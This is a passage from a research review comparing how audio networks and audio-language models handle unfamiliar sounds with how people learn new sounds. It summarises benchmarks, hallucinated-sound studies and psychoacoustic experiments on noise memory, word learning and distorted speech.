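The two experiments don't fully separate the effects of resemblance and variety. Drawing every training class from one group makes the training set less varied, so the rise from 25% to 39% happened despite the reduced variety. A varied training set is also more likely to contain a class similar to each test class, so variety may help partly by providing resemblance. The test classes in the first experiment resembled each other, which probably explains why its best score was lower than the second's.

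These scores don't show what current systems can do, because VGGish is a small, old encoder and 20 classes is a tiny training set. The test sounds were also probably new only to the added layers, not to VGGish. The direction of the result is still useful. A matching learned from dogs, wolves and cats should work better on foxes than one learned from engines and bells.

If related classes help, the text can also state how they are related. For example, a fox's description could name the family it shares with dogs and wolves. Shinoda, Shiohara and colleagues (2026), in *AnimalCLAP*, trained a version of CLAP on 4,225 hours of recordings of 6,823 species, with text that included each species' biological classification. They report that this improved the recognition of species left out of training.

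Field recordings remain difficult for such networks. In *Audio-to-Image Bird Species Retrieval without Audio-Image Pairs via Text Distillation* (2026), a language-audio network called BioLingual averaged 26% at naming species across six soundscape collections, with scores from 8% to 43%.

### Tuning on known labels can weaken new ones

An engineer with some labelled recordings can try to improve on hand-written phrases with *prompt tuning*, which replaces the words around the label, such as "this is a sound of", with lists of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the classifier does well on the known classes. Both encoders stay unchanged.

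Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Prompt Tuning for Audio-Language Models via Semantic Expansion*, tested this on 11 collections. They split the classes in each collection in half, tuned the prompts on 16 recordings from each class in one half, and tested on both halves.

| Prompts | Known classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 40.7% | 38.2% |
| Tuned with CoOp, a standard method | 65.0% | 34.1% |
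| Tuned with CoOp and related words | 64.4% | 43.0% |

Ordinary tuning raised the score on known classes by 24 points and lowered it on new ones by four. Jang and colleagues found that it also moved each label's embedding away from those of related words. After tuning, "bell" might no longer be close to "chime", and recognising a new label such as "chime" depends on that closeness. Ash similarly found that training on class labels spoiled an encoder's grouping of held-out sounds.

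Their remedy uses a language model to generate ten terms related to each known class. During tuning, a penalty applies if a label moves further from its own terms, or closer to those of other classes, than it was with ordinary phrases. This kept nearly all the gain on known classes and raised accuracy on new ones above the starting point. The encoders came from Pengi, an older network that got only about 15% of ESC-50 clips right with hand-written prompts, so these effects may differ in size for a stronger CLAP.

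### Finding a described sound in a long recording

Standard CLAP produces one embedding for a whole clip, so it can detect a fox without showing when it called. In *open-vocabulary detection*, the user specifies a sound, usually in words, and the program marks where it occurs. Detect Any Sound, the detector that Cai and colleagues built, does this in four steps:

1. A frozen CLAP network turns a phrase such as "sound of cats" into an embedding, called the *query*.
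2. Another encoder turns the recording into 50 embeddings per second.
3. One part of the network compares the query with the recording and with the queries for other sounds, then estimates the probability that the sound occurs anywhere in the clip.
4. Another part estimates, for each moment, the probability that the sound is present then, given that it occurs at all. The program multiplies the two probabilities.

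If a clip has an 80% chance of containing a cat, and a cat in it would have a 50% chance of being audible at a given moment, the chance that a cat is audible at that moment is 40%.

The main test used AudioSet clips with timed labels for 407 classes. Cai and colleagues removed the labels of the 99 rarest classes, each with less than six minutes of labelled sound, then measured how well the detector found those classes. All the detectors in the table use the same audio encoder design, and higher scores are better.

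| Detector | Query | Rare labels in training | Score on rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP, fine-tuned | Text | No | 16.1 |
| MGA-CLAP, fine-tuned | Text | No | 22.9 |
| MGA-CLAP, not fine-tuned | Text | No | 26.1 |
| Detect Any Sound | Text | No | 30.1 |
| Detect Any Sound | Recordings | No | 33.9 |
| Closed-set detector | None | Yes | 31.8 |
| Detect Any Sound | Text | Yes | 38.4 |

With text queries alone, Detect Any Sound scored 30.1 on classes left out of its training, close to a closed-set detector that had trained on the rare labels. Training the same network on the labels raised its text-query score to 38.4. Its best score for left-out classes, 33.9, came from using example recordings as queries, but these lasted up to six minutes per class, so that result belongs with few-shot learning.

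Fine-tuning MGA-CLAP on the common classes raised its score on them from 37.8 to 44.2 but lowered its score on the rare ones, as prompt tuning did in Jang and colleagues' tests.

Before removing the labels of the rare classes, Cai and colleagues added the broader categories of every sound, so a recording of a fusillade could stay in training under the label "gunshot". The rare classes were therefore not entirely new to the network. In one of their examples, the detector's output for "fusillade" closely follows its output for "gunshot" and "explosion", so part of the score may come from reusing a broader label learned in training.

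The detector normally processes a new query alongside the queries for all the known classes. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues stopped the new queries from using the known ones, and the score with text fell from 30.1 to 4.6. They suggest that the network places a new sound by its relation to known ones, as it might place "electric rotor drone" near "mechanical fan". But the known queries had always been available in training, so the unfamiliar setup could itself have lowered the score. The drop therefore doesn't show how much of the ability comes from these relationships.

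In *FlexSED*, Hai, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a second detector that takes text queries. Many recordings contain sounds that nobody labelled, and treating those sounds as absent would train the network to give wrong answers. They therefore used a language model to help choose which sounds to ask about in training.

### Models that answer in free text

CLAP can only rank phrases that somebody supplies. An *audio-language model* joins an audio encoder to a large language model, so it can generate a text answer to a question about a recording. In principle, such a model could identify the sound of a fox even if nobody had listed foxes as an option.

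In *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) compared these models with older kinds of classifier on 2,242 clips of everyday sounds, including sirens, doorbells, running water and appliance alarms. The clips fall into 23 classes, such as police siren and ambulance siren, which are grouped into 11 broader categories. The scores are F1, averaged over the classes.

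| System | Type | 11 categories | 23 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Audio-language model | 85.6% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Audio-language model | 77.0% | 50.1% |
| Kimi-Audio | Audio-language model, 7 billion weights | 67.5% | 32.9% |
| Microsoft's CLAP | Matches sound to text | 87.8% | 50.6% |
| SSLAM | Closed-set, AudioSet labels | 87.3% | 38.0% |
| YAMNet | Closed-set, AudioSet labels | 52.4% | 23.7% |

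For broad categories, CLAP and the best closed-set classifier did slightly better than the best audio-language model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the finer classes, but the comparison with the closed-set classifiers is uneven. The audio-language models and CLAP were given the 23 options, while the closed-set classifiers, SSLAM and YAMNet, scored their usual AudioSet labels, which the researchers then mapped to those options. AudioSet has no separate labels for types of doorbell or for near and distant water, so SSLAM and YAMNet could not make such distinctions.

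The audio-language models also missed some of these differences. All five labelled most clips of distant running water as nearby, and Kimi-Audio labelled 98% of police sirens as ambulance sirens. Some of the differences may not be audible in a short clip, since a quiet tap nearby can sound much like a loud one further away.

The wording of the four Gemini models' answers gave no useful warning of mistakes. A language model sorted the answers by how confident they sounded, and it rated between 92% and 100% of the wrong ones as highly confident. This is partly because the models were told to choose one option from the list and were not asked how sure they were. Still, the results don't support the hope that fluent reasoning would solve the problem of overconfident softmax scores.

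Longer reasoning didn't help either. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 360 words per answer on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 52. Within a single class, quick judgements and detailed analyses were about equally accurate. Quick judgements were right more often overall, mainly because the models gave them for easy sounds.

### Sounds that are not in the recording

A model that answers in free text isn't limited to a fixed list of sounds, but it can describe a sound that isn't there. In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) measured how often three open models did this by comparing the sounds named in each description with human annotations. They used one set of clips from AudioSet and another from DCASE's 2019 challenge, which consisted of artificial household recordings with little background noise.

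| Model | AudioSet: named sounds that were invented | AudioSet: clips with an invented sound | DCASE: named sounds that were invented | DCASE: clips with an invented sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 38.7% | 51.0% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 31.1% | 50.2% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | 23.8% | 37.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |

The AudioSet figures are uncertain. In a second sample of clips, scored with a different method, the share of invented sounds for Audio Flamingo 3 was 22.7%. Some sounds counted as invented may be real ones that the annotators missed. Still, the much lower rates on clean recordings suggest that the errors depend heavily on how clear the sounds are.

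One explanation is that the language model ignores the audio and writes words that usually go together. To test this, Sun and colleagues measured *attention*, the weight the model gives each part of its input as it writes a word. Audio Flamingo 3 gave the audio about as much total attention for invented sounds as for real ones, so ignoring the audio can't be the whole explanation.

However, the attention went to different parts of the recording. In one clip of running water and people talking, the model also predicted a goat. Sun and colleagues took the network's internal numbers for the moments that received the most attention and found the captions with the most similar numbers. The captions found for the water mentioned water, but those found for the goat described something else.

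Silencing the moments linked to the goat removed it from the next description, but it also removed the water. Sun and colleagues therefore silenced only the linked moments that did not also support other sounds. On AudioSet, this reduced the share of invented sounds from 22.7% to 14.9% for Audio Flamingo 3 and from 30.5% to 21.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The share for Step-Audio 2 mini barely changed, from 19.7% to 19.4%. With or without the correction, the models' descriptions covered less than 40% of the annotated sounds in the AudioSet clips.

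### Audio-language models on unfamiliar sounds

*WoW-Bench* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the calls of whales, seals and other marine mammals because sound libraries contain few of them, whereas sirens and doorbells are common in any large training collection. Only one of AudioSet's 527 labels is relevant to these animals. The models must pick the right species from a list, or the right description of the call, such as "whistle" or "clicks".

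| Model | Species | Description of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 22.2% | 63.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 54.6% | 75.3% |

All three did much better with descriptions than with names. A model can match "whistle" to a sound that was not in its training data, because the data includes other whistles, but "melon-headed whale" helps only if the model has learned what that animal sounds like. Labels for unusual sounds may therefore work better if they describe the sound as well as name it.

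Kim and colleagues also found that models often name a sound first and then infer its properties from the name. In one task, a model had to decide which of three sounds was identical to a reference, and the right answer was sometimes "none". The researchers read 44 such questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash got wrong. The model gave a reason in 28 of them, and in 16 of those it sorted the sounds into categories, such as "crying baby", and treated two sounds in the same category as identical. This would be especially harmful with a new sound, because the nearest familiar category would be wrong.

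The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier, and later models have improved on other tasks. In Abdoli and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost nine points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on broad categories. *AudioCapBench* (2026) used a language model to grade descriptions of everyday sounds on a scale up to ten. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.8 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 4.6.

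A higher score doesn't always mean that a model makes better use of the audio. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (2026) tests newer open models on animal sounds, then repeats the questions with the recording replaced by noise or removed. A model called AF-Next chose the right acoustic description 50.1% of the time with the recording and 43.2% of the time without it, so the wording of the options must have given away many of the answers. Qwen3-Omni depended more on the audio, scoring 47.0% with the recording and 13.5% with noise in its place.

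Abdoli and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't accept audio, so these leading general models couldn't be tested this way in mid-2026. Newer models that do accept audio include MiMo-V2.6, which *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026) covers, and Gemini 3.8, which appears in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026). Both papers test speech, so they don't show how well these models would identify a whale from its sound, and the WoW-Bench scores of the models' predecessors are a poor guide to that.

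## How people learn new sounds from a few hearings

A person who has heard a fox once may recognise the sound the next time. They might remember that exact call, recognise the call of a different fox, or work out what kind of thing made the noise. Psychologists have mostly tested these abilities in separate experiments, and people learn much faster in some than in others.

### Remembering an exact sound

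Most everyday sounds resemble something a listener already knows, which makes it hard to measure how quickly the listener learned them. In 2010 Trevor Agus, Simon Thorpe and Daniel Pressnitzer avoided this problem by using white noise, a random hiss like that of an untuned radio. A computer can generate a new sample for every trial, and to an untrained ear the samples all sound alike. Kumar, Bonnici and colleagues (2014), a team that included Agus and Pressnitzer, describe the procedure in *Representations of specific acoustic patterns in the auditory cortex and hippocampus*:

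1. On some trials, the listener hears one second of random noise. On others, the listener hears half a second of noise twice in a row, with no gap.
2. The listener presses a button to report whether the noise repeated.
3. Most samples occur in only one trial, but one of the repeated samples keeps coming back, and nobody tells the listener this.

Listeners who detect the repetition more often in the recurring sample than in new ones must have remembered something about it from earlier trials.

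According to Seitz, in *Sensory Learning* (2010), some listeners went from guessing to a perfect score on a recurring sample after four trials. Nobody had asked them to memorise anything or told them whether their answers were right. Weeks later, they still did better on the samples they had learned, but not on new ones. Four trials was the best case and may not be enough for a lasting memory, because listeners completed 50 trials with each sample before the long-term test.

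Later experiments give a better idea of the typical gain. Andrillon, Pressnitzer and colleagues (2017), in *Formation and suppression of acoustic memories during human sleep*, tested 20 people with snippets of noise lasting a fifth of a second. Each trial played a snippet five times. After 16 trials, or 80 playings, listeners did better on recurring snippets than on new ones by about 0.36 standard deviations, a modest gain, on a score that combined accuracy and speed. They still did better on the recurring snippets the next morning.

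Viswanathan, Rémy and colleagues (2016), in *Long Term Memory for Noise*, retested 25 listeners about a month after they had heard each recurring sample in 20 trials. The listeners detected the repetition in old samples 25 percentage points more often than in new ones. This difference probably overstates how well people remember a typical sample, because the researchers retested each person only on samples that the person had detected in at least 16 of the 20 trials. Some samples may have met that threshold because they contained a feature that the person found easy to hear from the start and would still find easy a month later.

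People seem to remember something other than a copy of the waveform, possibly some very brief feature of each sample. Seitz reports that listeners kept their advantage when Agus and colleagues played the samples backwards or sped them up. When Viswanathan and colleagues cut old samples into pieces of 10 or 20 milliseconds and shuffled the pieces, listeners still detected the repetition 16 points more often than in new samples. Different people probably learned different features, since no sample passed the 16-trial test for everyone.

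The order of the sounds matters much more in tone patterns. In *Long-term implicit memory for sequential auditory patterns in humans*, Bianco, Harrison and colleagues (2020) played listeners rapid sequences of 50-millisecond tones, all drawn from the same 20 pitches. Half of the sequences began in random order and then switched to a repeating cycle of 20 tones, and listeners pressed a key as soon as they noticed the change. Most cycles were new, but three recurred about every three minutes.

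After six recurrences, listeners noticed the old cycles about 140 milliseconds sooner than new ones. The advantage levelled off at about 230 milliseconds, the length of nearly five tones. By the end of the second day, each old cycle had occurred in 18 trials, and the 14 listeners who returned seven weeks later showed no measurable loss. Learning a second set of cycles didn't erase the first.

Playing the cycles backwards removed the advantage, but starting them at a different tone did not. The advantage also depended on immediate repetition. In another experiment, random tones separated the two copies of a pattern by 1.7 seconds on average. Listeners got somewhat better at spotting these patterns, but after 12 trials with each, they had no speed advantage when they first heard the two copies back to back.

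People often learn recurring sounds without noticing that they recur. In Kumar and colleagues' study, five of the seven listeners said that no sound had come back, although the group did better on all three recurring sounds. Seitz, however, writes that listeners in the original noise experiments could identify the recurring samples. Bianco and colleagues' listeners could pick out old cycles slightly better than chance, but those who did so best did not reliably have the largest speed advantage.

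Seitz suggests that rapid learning depends on attention to the sounds and repeated practice in telling them apart. Later results suggest that some learning needs neither. Andrillon and colleagues played new noises to sleeping people, who did better the next morning with noises they had heard during REM sleep, the stage when most vivid dreams occur. Noises heard during non-REM sleep were harder to learn afterwards than completely new ones. Kang, Auksztulewicz and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Auditory Pattern Learning in the Auditory Cortex*, found that the brains of anaesthetised rats responded more weakly to recurring patterns of chords than to new ones, but found no such difference for white noise. A weaker response doesn't show that a rat would recognise the pattern when awake.

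A computer can easily remember an exact sound by storing the recording. Bianco and colleagues compared their listeners with a program that counts which tone follows each short run of tones. With perfect memory, the program had a large advantage on the old cycles almost at once. The researchers had to make its memories fade and add random errors to slow its learning to about the human rate. The altered program would have lost its advantage within a day, whereas people kept theirs for weeks. These experiments show that human memory for sound is surprisingly durable, but they don't explain how people recognise a bark they have never heard before.

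### Recognising new examples of the same kind

*One-shot learning of generative speech concepts* (Lake, Lee and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people could recognise a new word in a different voice. English speakers who knew no Japanese heard one recording of each of 20 Japanese words. They then heard another talker say one of the words and had to pick the matching recording. They were wrong less than 3% of the time, compared with 95% for guessing.

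"One-shot" here means one recording, but people could replay the clips while choosing, so they didn't have to remember the words for long. The test measured whether they could tell which differences between two recordings mattered.

Lake and colleagues gave the same test to a program that had learned from ten hours of unlabeled speech. The program divides speech into short segments and sorts them into 100 recurring units, which roughly correspond to consonants and vowels. It represents a new word as a sequence of these units. For comparison, the researchers used *dynamic time warping*, an older method that requires no training. It stretches two recordings until they line up as well as possible and measures the remaining difference.

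| Listener or program | Errors, talkers of the same sex | Errors, talkers of different sexes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Program trained on Japanese | 7.5% | 21.8% |
| Program trained on English | 16.8% | 34.5% |
| Dynamic time warping | 19.8% | 43% |

The program trained on Japanese did better than the one trained on English, but their training speech differed in more than language. The Japanese speech came from the same collection as the test words and could include the same talkers.

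Lake and colleagues argue that people learn new words quickly because they build them from parts they already know. As evidence, they report that their program got at least 88% of its answers wrong when they replaced a quarter or half of its units at random, or allowed it only one unit. This shows that the program depends on its units, but not that every learner needs them, because time warping has no learned units and was right about 80% of the time when the talkers were of the same sex. The difference between time warping and the English-trained program is a better measure of the units' value. It was only 3 points for talkers of the same sex, but 8.5 points for talkers of different sexes, whose recordings of a word differ more.

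Japanese speech sounds correspond roughly to a subset of English ones, so the listeners already knew most of the parts. In *Memory for incidentally learned categories evolves in the post-learning interval*, Gabay, Karni and colleagues (2023) used artificial nonspeech sounds instead. The sounds formed four categories with six examples each, and two of the categories had no single defining feature.

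Participants pressed a key to show where a mark had appeared on a screen. Before each mark, they heard five sounds from one category. The category predicted the mark's location, but nobody told them this. If they had learned the categories, they should respond more slowly when the researchers broke the link between sound and location.

One group heard five different examples before each mark, and another heard the same example five times. On the first day, breaking the link slowed the first group by 37 milliseconds and the second by only 4, which could easily be chance. The next day, the delays were 30 and 22 milliseconds. A separate group that took a three-hour daytime break without sleep showed no such improvement. On the tenth day, people in both main groups could also match new sounds to the right locations better than chance.

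Six examples per category were therefore enough for people to recognise new members, but only after they had heard those examples many times. *Speech is not special… again* cites other experiments in which people learned categories of non-speech sounds that no single cue defined, and in which birds learned categories of human consonants. Learning a category of sounds evidently doesn't require language.

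### When learning stays with one talker

Rapid learning can also be narrow. In *Rapid but specific perceptual learning partially explains individual differences* (Banai, Karawani and colleagues, 2022), native Hebrew speakers transcribed spoken Hebrew sentences shortened to 30% of their normal duration. In the first experiment, people who transcribed only ten sentences got 20% of the words right, and about a week later they got 33% right on new sentences by the same talker.

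The second experiment tested whether such learning carried over to another voice. Four groups practised with 20 sentences, and a fifth had no practice. The table shows the share of words each group transcribed correctly straight afterwards.

| Practice | Talker 1 | Talker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 19% |
| 20 different sentences, talker 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 20 different sentences, five talkers | 30% | 22% |
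| Four sentences, five times each, talker 1 | 29% | 22% |
| One sentence, 20 times, talker 1 | 26% | 18% |

Only the group that practised with 20 different sentences spoken by one talker clearly beat the group without practice, and only on that talker's speech. A week later, its lead had shrunk from 13 points to 4, partly because the group without practice had learned from taking the tests.

The order of the tests weakens the evidence for narrow learning. Everyone transcribed ten sentences by talker 1 before hearing talker 2, so the comparison for the new voice was between people who had heard 30 fast sentences and people who had heard ten. If the first ten sentences helped with any voice, both groups would have benefited. The result shows that 20 more sentences added little, but it doesn't show that all of the learning was tied to one voice.

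Practice with five talkers didn't help listeners much, even with talker 2, one of the five. Gabay and colleagues, by contrast, found that people learned faster when they heard varied examples together. Perhaps four sentences per talker were too few for listeners to get used to any of the voices.

The people who matched Japanese words had no such trouble with a change of talker. They had spent their lives recognising the same word in different voices at normal speed, whereas Banai and colleagues' listeners had no experience of speech at more than three times normal speed.

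### Working out what made a sound

None of these experiments asked listeners what had produced a sound. Someone who has never heard a gong might still judge from its long ring that it is metal, from its sudden start that something struck it, and from the echoes that it hangs in a large hall. Unlike learning a category, this requires no earlier example of a gong. These judgments are hard because the effects of the object, the strike and the room reach the ear combined, so a slow fade could come from the metal or from the hall.

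Researchers only partly know how well people separate a sound from its surroundings. *From sound to source* (2026) reports that they still need to measure how echoes and background noise affect human recognition of everyday sounds. But experiments have identified two ways people can learn to separate a sound from others that overlap with it.

One way people learn a new sound is through repetition. McDermott, Wrobleski and Oxenham (2011) found that listeners can pick out an unfamiliar source if it repeats while the sounds mixed with it change. This gets around an apparent problem, that listeners must know what a source sounds like to pick it out of a mixture but can't learn this without first picking it out. If a theremin plays the same phrase over rain, then traffic, then speech, only the theremin's part of the mixture stays the same, so a listener can learn its sound without ever hearing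 it alone.

People can also learn background noise. In *Noise schemas aid hearing in noise*, Hicks and McDermott (2024) asked listeners to detect sounds against real-world noise. In one experiment, the same kind of noise recurred throughout a block of 40 trials, with a new sample each time so that listeners couldn't rely on memory of an exact recording. Listeners detected sounds better when the kind of noise recurred. Some of this improvement could come from *adaptation*, in which the hearing system responds less to a continuing sound. However, listeners also did better with backgrounds that recurred only occasionally, which known forms of adaptation wouldn't explain.

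Neither study tested whether people can infer materials, actions or the size of a room. Researchers could test this directly by striking unfamiliar metal and wooden objects in a small room and a large hall, then asking listeners about the object and the room separately. If listeners often mistook wood in the hall for metal in the small room, they would be confusing the effects of the material with those of the echoes.

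### How much comes from years of listening

An adult who learns a sound from one recording has already had about 117,000 hours of listening (16 waking hours a day for 20 years), or 20 times the length of AudioSet. Comparing this adult with a network trained from scratch on the same recording would therefore be unfair. A closer match is a pretrained network that receives a few examples, as in few-shot classification.

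The experiments mostly support this objection.

| Sounds | Earlier experience | Practice | Did learning extend to new examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese words | Similar speech sounds, many talkers | One recording per word | Yes, to new talkers |
| Very fast speech | The language, but not the speed | 20 sentences | Little, to a new talker |
| Artificial categories | No close equivalent | Six examples per category, heard many times | Yes, to new members |

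People generalised from a single recording only when they had long experience of the kind of variation in the test. The noise experiments don't contradict this, because a random sample has no other examples of its kind for listeners to recognise. However, the tasks also differ in other ways. For example, Gabay and colleagues' participants didn't know there were categories to learn, and might have needed fewer hearings if someone had told them.

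The objection doesn't mean that quick learning takes an adult's lifetime of experience. Lake and colleagues cite an experiment in which children aged three and four seemed to notice "chromium" as a new word when an adult used it in a request, and some later tried to say it. But a three-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 13,000 hours of possible listening. After ten hours of unlabelled Japanese, Lake and colleagues' program got 92.5% of its answers right when the talkers were of the same sex, so a useful set of speech units can come from much less listening. With talkers of different sexes, the program still made more than seven times as many errors as people.

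Matching the hours of audio would not by itself make the comparison fair. People can often see or touch what is making a sound, while AudioSet supplies a ten-second clip and its labels. It also matters which sounds the learner has heard before. SpurAudio's large encoders had probably been pretrained on coughs and chainsaws before they received five examples of each, much as the English speakers already knew most of the sounds in the Japanese words.

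Testing people and networks on artificial sound categories like Gabay and colleagues' would make the comparison fairer, because neither would have learned those sounds before. Engineers could also measure the effect of earlier experience directly by removing related sounds from a network's pretraining data and repeating the test, which can't be done with adult listeners.

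## Testing people and networks on the same sounds

Experiments on how people learn sounds and tests of sound classifiers have mostly used different recordings, so their scores can't be compared directly. A few studies have tested people and classifiers on the same sounds, or at least on the same kinds of distortion.

### What a fair comparison needs

The tester should give people and networks the same clips and answer choices. Both should learn what the labels cover before the test starts, and the tester should put their results on a common scale.

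The way people are asked to answer can greatly change how well they seem to recognise sounds. Engineers can make sounds that a speech recogniser accepts as a spoken command but that people reportedly hear as noise. That claim came from asking people to write down what they heard. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) gave listeners easier tasks with the same kind of sound. The listeners could distinguish the hidden speech from closely matched sounds without speech, complete common phrases, and solve simple maths problems spoken in this way. The writing task had concealed much of what they could hear. A closed-set classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so people compared with it should choose from the same list.

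The score has to allow for the fact that some people say "yes" more readily than others. Suppose a listener hears a series of clips and reports whether each one contains a dog. The *hit rate* is the share of clips with a dog that get a "yes", and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of clips without a dog that get a "yes". Psychologists combine the two in a score called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

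Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the area under the curve lies to the left of its centre, so Φ⁻¹(50%) is 0. Φ⁻¹(80%) is 0.84, because 80% of the area lies to the left of a point 0.84 standard deviations above the centre, and Φ⁻¹(20%) is −0.84. A listener with 80% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Someone who is guessing has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0.

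A more cautious listener might have only 50% hits but 4.6% false alarms, which also gives a d′ of 1.68. If half the clips contain a dog, the first listener is right 80% of the time and the cautious one 73%, although both can tell the two kinds of clip apart equally well.

A network produces a score for "dog" instead of a yes or no, so the tester can calculate the network's AUROC and convert it to d′. If the scores for clips with and without dogs follow bell curves of equal width, d′ is √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC). An AUROC of 0.883 then corresponds to a d′ of 1.68.

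### Everyday sounds, mixed and distorted

*From sound to source*, by Sagarika Alavilli and Josh McDermott, comes closest to meeting these conditions for everyday sounds. It covers 51 categories, such as coughing and cars. Listeners first heard two recordings of each category, labelled with its name. In each trial, they heard a clip once, then answered a written yes-or-no question about whether it contained a particular category. The correct answer was "yes" half the time. The question came after the clip because the networks could not listen for one particular sound. The networks received the same test clips.

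In the first experiment, 196 people listened to scenes of one to five overlapping sounds, each lasting up to a second. Their d′ fell as the number of sounds rose but stayed above zero even with five. In the second, 170 people heard single sounds in 68 conditions, one of which was the unaltered original. The others included echoes, faster and slower playback, clipping, short segments played backwards, and filters that removed high or low frequencies. Filtering reduced performance the most. Changes in timing reduced it much less, and echoes had little effect.

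Alavilli and McDermott compared these results with those of eight computer systems. They trained or fine-tuned all eight on 1.5 million artificial scenes, made by combining 16,357 clips from the same 51 categories with simulated room echoes. The last column of the table gives the typical difference (root mean square) between each system's d′ and people's across the five scene sizes, where 0 would be a perfect match.

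| System | Pretraining | Difference from people |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on a simulated inner ear | None | 1.33 |
| Simple classifier on simulated auditory cortex | None | 0.91 |
| Two convolutional networks based on VGGish | None | 0.62 each |
| CochCNN, a convolutional network | None | 0.44 |
| CochCNN | AudioSet | 0.42 |
| VGGish | AudioSet | 0.39 |
| SSAST, a transformer | AudioSet and recorded speech, without labels | 0.38 |

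When the researchers averaged over scene sizes and compared scores across the 51 categories, SSAST was the only system that did not score significantly worse than people. The test could have missed a small difference, and the categories that were hard for SSAST were not quite the same as those that were hard for people. The highest correlation between any system's scores and people's across categories was 0.88, while the correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.97.

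The results were clearer for distorted sounds, on which all eight systems, including SSAST, did significantly worse than people. They fell furthest behind on filtered sounds. The networks' training included simulated echoes, but the researchers had not deliberately included any of the other distortions. People have often heard sounds through walls and windows, which filter out some frequencies more than others, and Alavilli and McDermott suggest this difference as one reason for the gap. Training the same networks on filtered clips would test the idea. It could also be useful in practice, since a cheap microphone weakens some frequencies in a similar though usually milder way.

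The networks pretrained on large collections matched people best in both experiments. The benefit of pretraining is harder to isolate, because most of the networks also differed in design. CochCNN had the same design with and without pretraining, and in the scenes, pretraining reduced its difference from people only from 0.44 to 0.42. The gap between the two versions of VGGish was larger, but one received a mel spectrogram and the other received the output of the simulated ear.

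Some features of the method probably favoured either the people or the networks. The researchers excluded 94 of the 460 people they recruited, for failing a headphone check or missing too many easy questions, which should have raised the human scores. The networks benefited from being scored by AUROC, which requires no decision about when to say "yes", while people had to make that decision on every trial and any lapse of attention counted against them. VGGish was at a disadvantage because it could use only the middle 0.96 seconds of each two-second input.

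These experiments did not include unseen classes. The networks had trained on all 51 categories, and adults already know what a cough and a car sound like, so the results show how well people and networks recognise known sounds in new recordings, mixtures and distortions. They could help someone decide whether to trust a bark detector to work through a closed door. They don't show whether a person or a network would learn a new sound, such as a fox's call, more quickly.

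### Distorted speech

The record of human results is longer for speech, because psychologists have been distorting speech since the 1950s to find out which parts listeners need. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, applied many of these distortions to the input of several speech-to-text networks. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

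Adolfi and colleagues made a looser comparison than Alavilli and McDermott. They looked for similarities in the shape of the curves, such as the point at which performance collapses, and did not compare whether people or networks scored higher. Their human results came from earlier studies, so people and networks were not tested on the same clips.

For many distortions, the error curves for people and networks had similar shapes. People still understand a recording perfectly when each successive 50-millisecond piece is played backwards, and they understand some of it even when the pieces are longer than 100 milliseconds. The networks' errors rose over much the same range. Shuffling the individual waveform values within each piece is more destructive, and speech became unrecognisable to both people and networks when the pieces were around two milliseconds long. Both also recognised stretched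 speech better than speech compressed by the same factor.

These similarities don't establish that networks process speech as people do. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the similarities may simply reflect where the information in speech lies. If a distortion destroys the only cues to a word, any listener that depends on those cues will fail, however it processes sound.

People and networks performed differently when the researchers replaced parts of the speech with silence or covered them with noise. People can follow speech with a large fraction missing if the gaps are short, about 10 to 100 milliseconds. The networks also differed from one another. The one that most closely matched people was a transformer that took the raw waveform as input and had been pretrained without labels.

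The clearest failure came with *repackaged* speech, which an experimenter makes in two steps:

1. Speed up the recording until people have trouble understanding it. In the human studies, they did worst when it was nearly three times its normal speed.
2. Cut the fast speech into short pieces and insert silence between them, so that the pieces arrive at about the original pace.

The silence adds no information about the words, yet people understand much more with it than without it. They do best when the silence makes up for the time lost to compression, and worse when the silences are longer than that. None of the networks improved at any setting, and their errors increased as the silences grew longer.

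Adolfi and colleagues discuss several explanations for the human recovery. One is that the silences realign the speech with a regular rhythm in brain activity. Another is that the brain analyses sound over two time spans at once, one of roughly 25–50 milliseconds and one of 150–250 milliseconds, and can rely on the longer span when compression has disrupted the shorter. They conclude that the networks lack a mechanism of this kind and that more training or a larger network would not supply it.

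That conclusion goes further than the evidence. None of the networks was trained on repackaged speech, and such training might teach them to use the silences. It is still striking that people manage without special training, and that convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks all failed in the same way. These networks date from 2022 or earlier, and later speech recognisers might behave differently.

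### Sounds that a network treats as the same

A distortion test can reveal only the differences between people and networks that a researcher thought to test. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that finds differences automatically. The researchers looked for pairs of sounds that a network could barely tell apart, then checked whether people heard the same word in both.

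They call the artificial sound in each pair a *model metamer*. To make one, they took these steps:

1. Play the network a clip of clear speech and record the numbers it produces at one of its layers.
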